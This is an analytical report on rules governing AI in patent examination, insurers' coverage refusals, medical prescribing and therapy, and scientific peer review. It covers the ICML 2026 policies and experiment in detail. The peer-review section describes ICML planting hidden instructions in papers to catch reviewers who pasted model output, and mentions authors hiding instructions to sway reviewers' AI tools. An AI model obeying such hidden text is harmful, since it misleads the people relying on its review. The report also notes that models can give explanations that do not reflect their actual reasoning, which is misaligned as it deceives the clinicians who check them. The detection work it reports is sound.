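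Examiners have worked under much tighter limits. Lass's *AI Usage by USPTO Employees* recounts that an internal memo in 2023 barred the office's staff from using generative AI for any purpose, citing security and bias. Staff could still use approved AI search tools, and examiners have long used one that finds documents similar to an application. At a webinar on 29 April 2026, officials said examiners still could not use generative AI for official examination, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026). Supervisors had been testing a tool since the previous year. The office does not seem to have lifted the restriction since the webinar, so an attorney may use generative AI to answer a rejection that the examiner had to write without it.

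The office does not plan to keep this difference for long. It intends to run small pilots in which AI drafts summaries of inventions, outlines what a claim covers and matches each part of a claim to earlier publications. It has promised not to expand them without clear evidence of better quality. In October, Barry Schindler, the acting head of the patent side, said that AI agents could help examiners shorten review to one year, according to Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*. These arguments about error and speed imply that the restriction will end once the tools are good enough. The examiner, though, is to remain the author of record and final decision-maker however well the tools perform.

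The office's trademark side has moved faster. Its examining attorneys decide whether to register a brand name or logo, and since 1 July 2026 they have all had access to an in-house language model that can summarise, research and draft (USPTO's *Head of the class*). Like patent examiners, they make decisions that take judgment, such as whether two logos are confusingly similar, so neither their role nor their discretion explains why they got the model first. The likelier reasons are that patent examination is technically harder, unpublished patent applications contain trade secrets, and managers on the two sides accept different levels of risk.

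Early results suggest some reason for caution about AI patent searches. In a pilot that began in October 2025, the patent office runs an AI search and sends the applicant up to ten documents before examination starts. By mid-April 2026 it had received 169 requests for 3,200 places, though a $450 fee, which the office waived in March, may have discouraged applicants. One attorney told IPWatchdog that three of the ten documents were barely relevant and the other seven "missed the mark by miles", but this is only one complaint. AI has done better at sorting trademark applications into classes, which now takes seconds. IPWatchdog's explanation is that a classification is easier to define and check than a search for relevant inventions.

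### Limits on the people who apply

None of the laws on automated decisions restricts the use of AI by the people those decisions affect. Someone who has lost a benefit may have a chatbot write the appeal and usually doesn't have to say so.

The limits agencies have begun to set mostly concern signatures and the volume of submissions. At the USPTO, an AI tool may not sign a document or hold an account, and an attorney may not let the tool insert her signature. The office is also concerned about lists of prior art, because applicants must disclose relevant publications they know of and AI makes it easy to submit hundreds. Whoever signs the list must review every item and remove the clearly irrelevant ones, since overloading an examiner with documents can itself break the rules. Officials are also considering whether applicants should disclose the AI tools, models and training data they used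 to develop an invention.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, went further in 2025, announcing that it would not consider grant applications substantially developed by AI and would accept no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher. Some researchers had been submitting dozens. AI has made applications much quicker to write, but a person still needs hours to judge each one, so an agency that does not let its own decision-makers use AI has a particular reason to limit how many applications it receives.

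## Health insurance and treatment: who may use AI to refuse, request or prescribe care

In the United States, a patient decides whether to have an operation, but the patient and doctor must then act as advocates to the insurer's reviewer, who decides whether to pay for it. If the insurer refuses, patients who cannot afford the bill often go without treatment, even though the insurer has not forbidden it.

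State lawmakers have limited AI most tightly when insurers use it to refuse coverage. Doctors and patients may use it almost freely to request coverage, and the rules on AI in treatment vary widely.

### Limits that bind refusals but not approvals

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, though they may use it to process doctors' requests (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the field, may make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The AI tool also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A professional must make an individualized determination for each member, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024).

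The ban names only outcomes that hurt the patient, so an insurer can let software approve a request within seconds. (Another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians. Read literally, it would cover approvals too, but the legislature doesn't seem to have meant that.)

The one-way limit is older than AI. Before SB 1120, California already reserved refusals for licensed clinicians, and UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, applies a similar rule to its own staff. Its care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a stay in a nursing facility but must refer possible refusals to a physician. SB 1120 in effect applies the same limit to software.

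Several states, including Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas, passed similar laws in 2025, but their wording differs. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI as the "sole basis" for refusing care as unnecessary, while Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". A Nebraska doctor who glances at the software's suggestion to refuse care and agrees with it has arguably complied, since the software was not the only basis, but the same doctor in Texas may have broken the law. The word "solely" in the EU's data protection law caused the same difficulty, which the EU's Court of Justice resolved in the SCHUFA case on credit scores.

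The California bill's limit on AI refusals but not approvals is better explained by who bears the harm of a mistake than by the software's flaws. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, and the insurer can protect itself by testing its software, whereas a wrong refusal harms a patient who had no say in choosing the software. The patient's own doctor has also judged the care worthwhile, so any care the software approves has already had one human check. Senator Becker's office, which promoted the bill, quoted supporters who said that an algorithm doesn't fully understand a patient's history and can produce erroneous or biased decisions, but that argument applies to approvals as much as to refusals.

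Under one-way limits, if software approves the easy requests, the insurer's doctors see only the ones it would not approve, and they may come to assume that these should be refused.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

According to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time.

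Cigna used a program called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare the code for a treatment with the code for the patient's illness. If Cigna's coverage policy did not list that illness as a reason for that treatment, the program sent the claim to a medical director, a doctor working for the insurer, who could sign the refusal. Patients sued, alleging that the doctors signed refusals without real review.

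Cigna gave its side in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both parties summarised the dispute. It said that it designed PxDx to speed up payment for necessary care, and that its directors looked at the codes, the policy and other basic information before signing. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that patients could appeal, and that those who used doctors in its network should not have had to pay the refused bills.

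In March 2025 Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, dismissed the patients' claim for the benefits themselves because they had not pointed to plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let other claims continue. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge*, the plan terms required a "medical director" to decide whether care was necessary, and Drozd found that Cigna had abused its discretion by using the algorithm instead. He was ruling on the patients' allegations, before any trial.

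The case is still at an early stage. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides said Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the patients file their request to sue on behalf of a larger class by 29 October and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. The judge had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna also faces a parallel case in Connecticut.

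### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth lawsuit concerns care that patients were still receiving under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, gives this account in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

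naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. The families allege that UnitedHealth let this estimate determine when coverage ended. Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

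UnitedHealth Group denies that the program refuses anyone. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that only physicians refuse care, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators use the program's estimate to help plan a patient's discharge and set the date on which they next review the stay. About 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors work for naviHealth.

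Even if all of this is true, the program could still affect refusals. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a woman recovering from a hip fracture. The coordinator schedules a review for day 17, and a physician who has never seen the estimate must then decide whether she still needs daily skilled care. If the review had been scheduled for later, nobody would have considered ending her coverage that week. A rule about who signs a refusal does not cover a tool that influences when a patient's care is reviewed.

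The families' most quoted figure is that patients who appealed won about 90 percent of the time. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so fewer than two in every thousand refusals were shown to be wrong on appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be read as a "90 percent error rate" for all refusals, as some online posts have done. Better evidence comes from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, though the finding doesn't separate the effect of nH Predict from that of naviHealth and its incentives. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, cited that finding and required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's design and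 on how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators, but not the source code.

Most of the families' claims failed because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court has not ruled on this. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date by which the case should be ready for trial. She has since extended at least one earlier deadline, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

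### What a required signature achieves

In both cases the patients have a claim because the insurer promised that a clinician would decide. They do not have to prove that each refusal was medically wrong, which would take an expert and a full medical file for every patient. A signature rule therefore gives people something to enforce. It also puts the refusal in the name of a doctor, who could lose their licence.

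A doctor's signature is weak evidence that the doctor thought about the case. A minimum reviewing time would not ensure that they did, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. It would be more useful to publish how often the reviewing doctors disagree with the software. If they almost never disagree, either the software is excellent or the doctors aren't really checking, and a regulator could find out which by having independent doctors review a random sample of cases. The number of appeals can't be used to tell the difference, because so few people appeal.

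### Medicare's WISeR trial

A Medicare trial has produced a rough version of that number. The agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), started a programme called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington on 1 January 2026. Patients in traditional Medicare, which pays doctors directly, seldom need approval in advance. In these six states they now need it for more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste, including steroid injections for back pain and some back and neck surgery. Private technology companies handle the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

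In Texas, the companies approved about 62 percent of requests at first, and the rate rose to 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first stage. Without that review, Texas patients would have had a much higher chance of a mistaken refusal, although some requests may have failed only because of missing paperwork. The figures cover a short period in one state.

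The rules on pay are less reassuring because the companies' fees depend on requests that do not end in a paid claim, as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its fee for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that an appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and billed for it. Few surgeons will perform a spinal operation in the hope that Medicare later agrees to pay, so the companies will keep their fees for most wrong refusals.

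Early reports describe problems with the trial. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes reports of harm to patients in the same records. In June, Tahir (2026) reported in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". A *Snapshot Report* from the office of Senator Cantwell, who opposes the programme, found longer waits at hospitals in Washington State, using data from the hospitals' association.

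In WISeR's first six months, epidural steroid injections in the six states fell by about 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Services outside the programme did not change significantly. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) takes these figures from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA*. The counts included patients without Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients may have been larger.

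Supporters can fairly say that the programme reduced the number of procedures, most of which are of doubtful value. But the study doesn't show how many patients went without care they needed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, since requiring permission would probably have reduced the number of procedures even if people had handled every request.

A bill introduced in Congress in December 2025 would ban the WISeR Medicare trial and any similar later one, whether or not it uses AI. Its sponsors object to requiring prior approval for care at all, so a clinician's signature would not satisfy them.

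### Requests and appeals written with AI

A doctor who asks an insurer to pay for an operation may have AI write the whole request, and a patient who appeals a refusal may have AI write the whole appeal. None of the laws described above restricts this, and neither the doctor nor the patient has to tell the insurer. The doctor remains responsible for what the request claims, since inventing symptoms to obtain payment is fraud even if AI wrote the request.

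Even California, which regulates AI in medicine heavily, puts few duties on the doctor. The Medical Board of California (2026) notes that the state's medical practice act contains no specific duty to tell patients that a doctor uses AI. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics that use AI to generate messages to patients about their clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. That law does not cover letters to insurers.

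Using AI to make appeal letters easier to write could matter a great deal, because so few people appeal. Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, according to Potter. Patients or doctors appealed about 12 percent of those refusals and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. If AI doubled the number of appeals, the success rate would probably fall because more of the cases would be weak, but many more patients would get care that their insurer should have covered the first time.

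As with grant applications, the difficulty is volume, because the law still requires a clinician for every refusal. An insurer with twice as many requests must hire more doctors, approve more care or give each case less time. The last option is the cheapest, and it leads back to doctors signing refusals in 1.2 seconds. Insurers have some reason to complain that the law lets only the requesting side use AI freely, although they can automate every approval, and most requests are approved.

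### Decision-support software and the clinician who can check it

When a doctor chooses a treatment, AI acts as an adviser. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, asks whether the doctor can check the AI's advice. In January 2026, it revised its guidance on clinical decision-support software, meaning programs that suggest a diagnosis or treatment.

Under a 2016 law, software that supports medical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and published guidelines. It must give its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. A program that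 suggests a blood pressure drug and shows the patient's readings next to the relevant guideline could qualify, but one that gives only a risk score would be much less likely to.

The FDA's 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version. The agency used to expect exempt software to offer several options. It now says it will not enforce its device rules against a program that offers only one, if only one is medically appropriate. It still considers urgent decisions a poor fit for the exemption, because an emergency leaves no time to check a recommendation. Software that gives the same advice directly to patients does not qualify for the exemption.

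The FDA asks whether the clinician can review the basis for the software's advice, but not whether she does. PxDx handled claims rather than treatment, so the FDA's test never applied to it. It would have done well on this point, because any doctor could look up whether a code appeared in Cigna's policy. The patients allege that the doctors didn't look. A later section covers experiments on automation bias among clinicians, which bear on how often people check advice when they can.

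A language model can also write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it arrived at its recommendation. The doctor can still check the explanation against the guideline it cites, and that is probably what matters for the patient. But this check only confirms that there is a good reason for this recommendation. It does not show that the model will be right next time.

### AI therapy in Illinois and prescription renewals in Utah

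Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI talk to clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Professionals may also use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if they record or transcribe the session. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

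The core of Illinois's ban on AI therapy applies even if the client consents. An adult in Chicago who understands what a chatbot is and prefers it to a human therapist still cannot buy therapy from one. She can talk about her marriage with a general chatbot, because the law binds only those who offer therapy. The ban therefore removes products sold as therapy, which the state could have made safer, and leaves people with general chatbots that nobody designed for that purpose. The best defence of the ban is that someone in a mental health crisis may struggle to judge whether a chatbot is helping. California chose a narrower rule in 2025. It bars AI from misleading patients into thinking they are dealing with a licensed professional, according to the California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill.

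Utah, by contrast, began a trial with the company Doctronic in January 2026 in which AI renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial runs under a state programme that can temporarily suspend ordinary rules. Patients who already take a medicine answer questions online, and the system checks their answers and prescription history before renewing the drug or referring them to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may act alone in that class. The company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

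Before the trial, Doctronic reported that its treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. Renewing a prescription is a different and mostly easier task, so that figure predicts little about the trial. The doctors' check of the first 250 renewals is more relevant, but even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. For a drug that thousands of people take, that could mean dozens of wrong renewals.

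Utah's system, like an insurer's in California, can approve requests on its own and passes doubtful cases to a person. But the reason for this one-way limit in insurance does not apply to prescribing. An insurer loses money when its software wrongly approves an operation, whereas a patient is hurt when a prescribing system wrongly renews a drug after their kidneys have started to fail. Approvals therefore need the closer check in prescribing, and the review of the first 250 provides that check only at the start.

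### Consent and reversibility

A Utah patient who doesn't trust the system can ask a doctor instead or stop taking the pills, so the objection that a machine is exercising power over people mostly doesn't apply. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover her care hasn't agreed to let a machine decide. She may have signed up to the plan, but often her employer chose it, and the insurers in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases promised in their plan documents that a doctor would decide. Whether prior agreement can give a decision-maker authority is a harder question in arbitration, where both sides choose the person whose decision will bind them.

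A patient's consent has limits even in treatment. It means little if the AI is the only service she can afford or if she doesn't know what it tends to miss. She also cannot consent for other people, and her choice of an AI prescriber for antibiotics can affect them because overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

Some refusals that the state laws treat alike are harder to reverse than others, which is a reason to treat them differently. PxDx mostly handled bills for care that patients had already received, so a successful appeal could correct a mistake with money. UnitedHealth's decision came while Lokken was still in rehabilitation, and later payment can't restore weeks in which a patient might have learned to walk again. WISeR's refusals come before treatment, and patients can appeal only after receiving it. An appeal can undo a refusal only if it comes in time, so a refusal that stops or prevents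 care should get the fuller human review, with a quick appeal before the care ends. For a disputed bill, a fast automated answer and an easy appeal may serve the patient better than requiring a doctor's signature.

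## Peer review: the rules for authors and for reviewers

Scientific reviewers have less power than the doctors who review claims for insurers. When researchers submit a paper to a journal or conference, an editor sends it to several experts, who assess it and recommend whether to publish it. The editor then decides. The author is therefore an advocate, the reviewer an adviser and the editor a decision-maker. At one of the largest scientific conferences of 2026, reviewers faced tighter limits on AI than editors did, so the limits there did not follow people's power over others.

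### Two policies at ICML

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, almost four times as many as in 2023, and accepted 26.6 percent of them, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Its 17,886 reviewers reported to 1,728 area chairs, who do much of an editor's work. An area chair runs the discussion, writes a summary called a meta-review and recommends a decision to more senior chairs.

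ICML allows authors to use language models for writing and research. It holds them responsible for everything in the paper and treats low-quality AI-generated papers as misconduct. It also forbids them to hide instructions in a paper that would sway a reviewer's AI program.

In 2025, by contrast, the conference banned reviewers from using language models at all. Before setting the 2026 rules, the program chairs, who run the conference, surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of the 74 people who answered the version offering a complete ban, about 40 percent strongly preferred the ban as reviewers and about 30 percent strongly preferred permission. Asked as authors, about half would have required a ban for their own papers. The chairs adopted both the ban and the rule permitting use.

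Policy A forbids reviewers from using language models, except incidentally in tools such as search engines and spell checkers. Policy B lets reviewers give the paper to a model that does not train on it, ask about background concepts, look for related work and polish the finished review. They may not ask the model to summarize the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or draft the review. ICML published a sample workflow in which the reviewer writes down a judgment without the model and returns to it only to polish the text.

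Policy B is stricter about summaries than Victoria's rule for judges, who may have AI summarise case material as long as they still read it. Many reviewers wanted summaries, but the chairs thought allowing them would undermine human assessment. They allowed polishing because about 40 percent of those surveyed said a ban on writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing.

The conference then matched reviewers to papers. Authors stated whether they required Policy A or would accept Policy B, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. The conference assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. A paper whose authors required Policy A went only to reviewers under that policy, while other papers could have reviewers under both. Authors who required Policy A also had to accept it when they reviewed, so nobody could demand reviews without AI while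 using AI to review others.

Authors required Policy A for 29.4 percent of papers in the main track, fewer than the survey had suggested. Half of the reviewers accepted either policy. About 63 percent of reviewers worked under Policy A, although only 16 percent of those asked had preferred it.

The matching lets authors waive the ban on AI. Litigants don't have this choice in court. In New South Wales, for example, they cannot permit a judge to use AI to write the reasons for judgment.

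### Punishing reviewers through their own papers

ICML hid machine-readable instructions in the files it sent to reviewers, so that a review copied from a language model would often contain telltale wording. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the check flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. A person examined each flagged review, and the chairs estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

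ICML deleted the flagged reviews and rejected 497 papers without further consideration. It could reject them because every submitted paper must name one of its authors as a reviewer. Of the 506 people caught, 398 were reviewing under this rule, and the 497 papers were theirs. ICML also removed 51 reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews had failed the check.

ICML could punish reviewers far more easily than a court system can punish judges, because its reviewers are also authors with papers at stake, while a judge has no case of her own before the court. The penalty also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. The chairs did not claim that the flagged reviews were bad. They punished reviewers for breaking an agreement, whereas American courts fine lawyers for putting false statements before a judge.

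The check found only some of the violations, those by people who pasted in a model's output without looking closely. It flagged about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under Policy A and about 2.9 percent of those written under Policy B. The chairs took no action on the flagged Policy B reviews, since a reviewer who had only polished the text with a model might also have left a trace.

### The experiment

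ICML also used the two policies to run a randomized experiment, which Kim and colleagues describe. It included the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had accepted Policy B. A random tenth of these, 1,686 papers, had only reviewers under Policy A. The other 15,191 could have reviewers under either policy.

| Average result | Policy A reviewers only | Policy B allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
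| Paper's score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality (–2.5 to 2.5) | –0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and rated quality were statistically significant, and both were small. Longer reviews tend to get higher ratings, and the quality difference halved when the researchers controlled for length. An earlier experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, found that padding a review with text that added no information raised its rating.

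In a second comparison, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers who had accepted either policy, 1,008 to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. To control for differences between papers, they looked at the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Reviewers under Policy B wrote 199 more characters on average, but their scores, confidence and rated quality were almost the same as those under Policy A.

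The experiment measured the effect of a rule, which is smaller than the effect of AI if people ignore the rule. A program that detects AI-written text classified 48 percent of the reviews from people randomly assigned to Policy A as human-written, compared with 35 percent under Policy B. By that measure, the rule changed the writing of about one review in eight. If AI raised the score by half a point in those reviews and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by about 0.06, which is within the experiment's margin of error. The program may understate the rule's effect, though, because it does not detect other uses of AI, such as asking a model to explain a theorem.

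The results give little support to the idea that a complete ban produces better decisions than allowing limited help. They don't show what would happen if reviewers could let a model judge the paper, because neither policy allowed that.

### What reviewers did, and what they found acceptable

In July, after the decisions, Kim and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to everyone who had reviewed or served as a chair, except the people the conference had caught. They received 1,486 responses, 1,311 of them from reviewers.

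Among respondents under Policy A, 22.5 percent said they had used a language model anyway. Among those under Policy B, 91.5 percent had used one, and 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that the policy forbade. Nearly a quarter had brainstormed feedback or questions with the model, 16 percent had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 15 percent asked it for strengths or weaknesses. People who break rules are probably less willing to answer such a survey, so the true figures may be higher.

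Many reviewers blamed their workload or said they did not know the limits. Policy B did not explicitly allow or forbid using a model to check whether a paper was technically correct, and about 41 percent of respondents under it had done so. One reviewer admitted that the model may sometimes have influenced them "to change the final judgment".

About three-quarters of reviewers who used a model thought it had improved their reviews, and a similar share said it had saved time. The area chairs' ratings in the experiment suggest that any improvement was slight. This comparison is imperfect because the survey reached a small and fairly diligent part of the reviewer pool. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the finding that about 84 percent said they had checked the model's output very or extremely carefully.

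Respondents mostly agreed about which tasks AI should do. Large majorities would let reviewers use a model to edit their own text, understand a paper or find related work, but far fewer would let it draft a review or assess a paper's originality and significance. Asked about fully automated reviews, clearly labelled and added to the human ones, 54 percent supported some kind of trial and 30 percent opposed it.

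A minority objected to any AI use, however good the model. Among those who had avoided AI, about 12 percent of reviewers and 22 percent of area chairs said that reviewing is a job for peers. This reason resembles the argument based on authority that many lawyers in Victoria made about judging, although a reviewer has no authority to bind anyone.

Area chairs are closer to the decision than reviewers, but ICML gave them no specific guidance on AI. Of the 160 who answered the survey, 47 percent had used a language model in their work as chairs. Most of those who did used it to polish their writing or to combine the reviewers' views into a meta-review. A few asked it to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses, which Policy B forbade reviewers to do.

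### Rules in other fields

ICML's stricter policy is typical of medical journals, while its looser one is typical of AI conferences. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected the reviewer rules of 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026. Among the conferences, 21 percent banned AI for reviewers, 51 percent allowed limited use and 27 percent had no policy. Among the medical journals, 58 percent banned it, 38 percent allowed limited use and only one had no policy. Of the 18 medical journals that allowed limited use, 15 forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript.

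Journals within a single field also disagree. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) lists the rules that finance, accounting and economics journals had at the end of September. Some of these rules appear below beside those of ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Venue | May the reviewer give the paper to a model? | Polish the review? | Ask the model to judge? |
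|---|---|---|---|
| *Contemporary Accounting Research* | No | No | No |
| ICML, Policy A | No | No | No |
| *Journal of Financial Economics* | No | Yes, with disclosure | No |
| ICML, Policy B | Yes, if the tool protects privacy | Yes | No |
| ICLR | Only if it stays confidential | Yes, with disclosure | Not expressly forbidden, but requires disclosure |

*Contemporary Accounting Research* bars reviewers from using generative AI, even to improve the language of a finished report. Chief Justice Bell set the same limit for judges in New South Wales, although a reviewer's report only advises an editor.

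### Disclosure by both sides, and reviews that the conference supplies

ICLR applies almost the same rules to everyone. For its 2026 conference, it required authors, reviewers and area chairs to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for the result. A reviewer who has a model write the whole review does not automatically break the rules, but is responsible for any false statements in it and any breach of the paper's confidentiality. As a penalty, ICLR can reject the reviewer's own papers.

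When authors and reviewers must both disclose AI use, reviewers have more to lose. Reviewers who admit that a model wrote their criticism give the author a reason to dismiss it, whereas authors who admit that a model improved their prose lose little, because readers can still check the results. That may be one reason disclosure has not kept AI-written reviews rare. Lu and colleagues cite a detector's estimate that about 21 percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI.

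Some conferences now supply the AI themselves. In 2026 AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every main-track paper one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The AI review carried no score, and the conference did not let it replace a human reviewer. Lu and colleagues report that authors and committee members rated these reviews above human ones at identifying technical errors. NeurIPS ran a voluntary experiment in 2026 in which some reviewers got an official AI assistant that helped them analyse a paper but did not write the review. Outside the experiment, NeurIPS did not approve any use of language models in reviewing.

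NeurIPS limits which AI tools reviewers can use, much as courts in New York and Victoria limit tools. The conference can choose a supplier that keeps papers confidential, and can see how reviewers use the assistant. AAAI's labels also let authors and area chairs see which criticisms came from a machine, whereas at ICML an area chair had to guess. But a central system creates a risk that one model's mistakes will affect every paper.

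### How well models review

Lu and colleagues tested which parts of a reviewer's job a model can do. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 276 papers from finance conferences held in 2024, after its training data ended. They then checked which papers had been published in one of the top three finance journals within two years, and found 18. A paper that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) was 44 percent more likely to be published in one of those journals, a rise of 2.9 percentage points.

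The model's scores for correctness and clarity helped predict publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a well-known guide to refereeing, which stresses importance, did not help, and the newer GPT-5 showed a similar pattern. The researchers also found this pattern in 41 accounting papers. They conclude that models can do the technical check while people should judge a paper's contribution.

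Eighteen successes is a small number to support that conclusion. GPT-5's score for significance pointed in the right direction, and the sample was too small to rule out a useful signal. Every paper had already passed a conference's selection, and both models are more than a year old. The evidence that models can help with correctness is stronger than the evidence that they cannot judge importance.

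Other tests also found that models are good at raising objections. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 review 50 papers submitted to ICLR and compared its criticisms with those of the human reviewers. GPT-5 raised about half of the weaknesses the humans identified, while a single human reviewer raised about a quarter of those the other reviewers identified. But GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454, and after an adjustment for length the two did about equally well.

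The models were much worse at rating the quality of papers. The human reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two openly available models gave 7.9. The human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.5 points higher than rejected ones, and GPT-5 scored them 0.9 points higher. The two open models barely distinguished between the two groups.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o review 2025 ICLR papers, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7 out of 10, whatever their quality. People who wrote reviews with AI help distinguished between papers better than the model alone, but they were more lenient toward weak papers than reviewers who worked without it.

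Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. They examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written. At first there seemed to be such a bias. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, but scored other papers only 0.25 points higher.

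Most of the apparent favouritism disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. The two figures became 0.34 and 0.24, a gap that chance could explain. AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. This leniency helps authors who submit poor work, even without favouritism.

Sharma and colleagues therefore criticised ICML's matching in January 2026, before the reviews came in. They feared it would let in more weak papers written with AI. The experiment found no general rise in acceptances under Policy B, where the rate was half a percentage point lower. But Kim and colleagues did not report results separately for papers written with AI, so there may still have been a small effect on those papers.

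### NIH limits both sides

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) bans reviewers from using generative AI to analyse or criticise grant applications. AERA's *NIH Prohibits Use of Generative AI in Peer Review Process* (2023) quotes the agency's reason, that AI tools offer "no guarantee of where data are being sent". NIH wrote the ban into the confidentiality agreements that reviewers sign.

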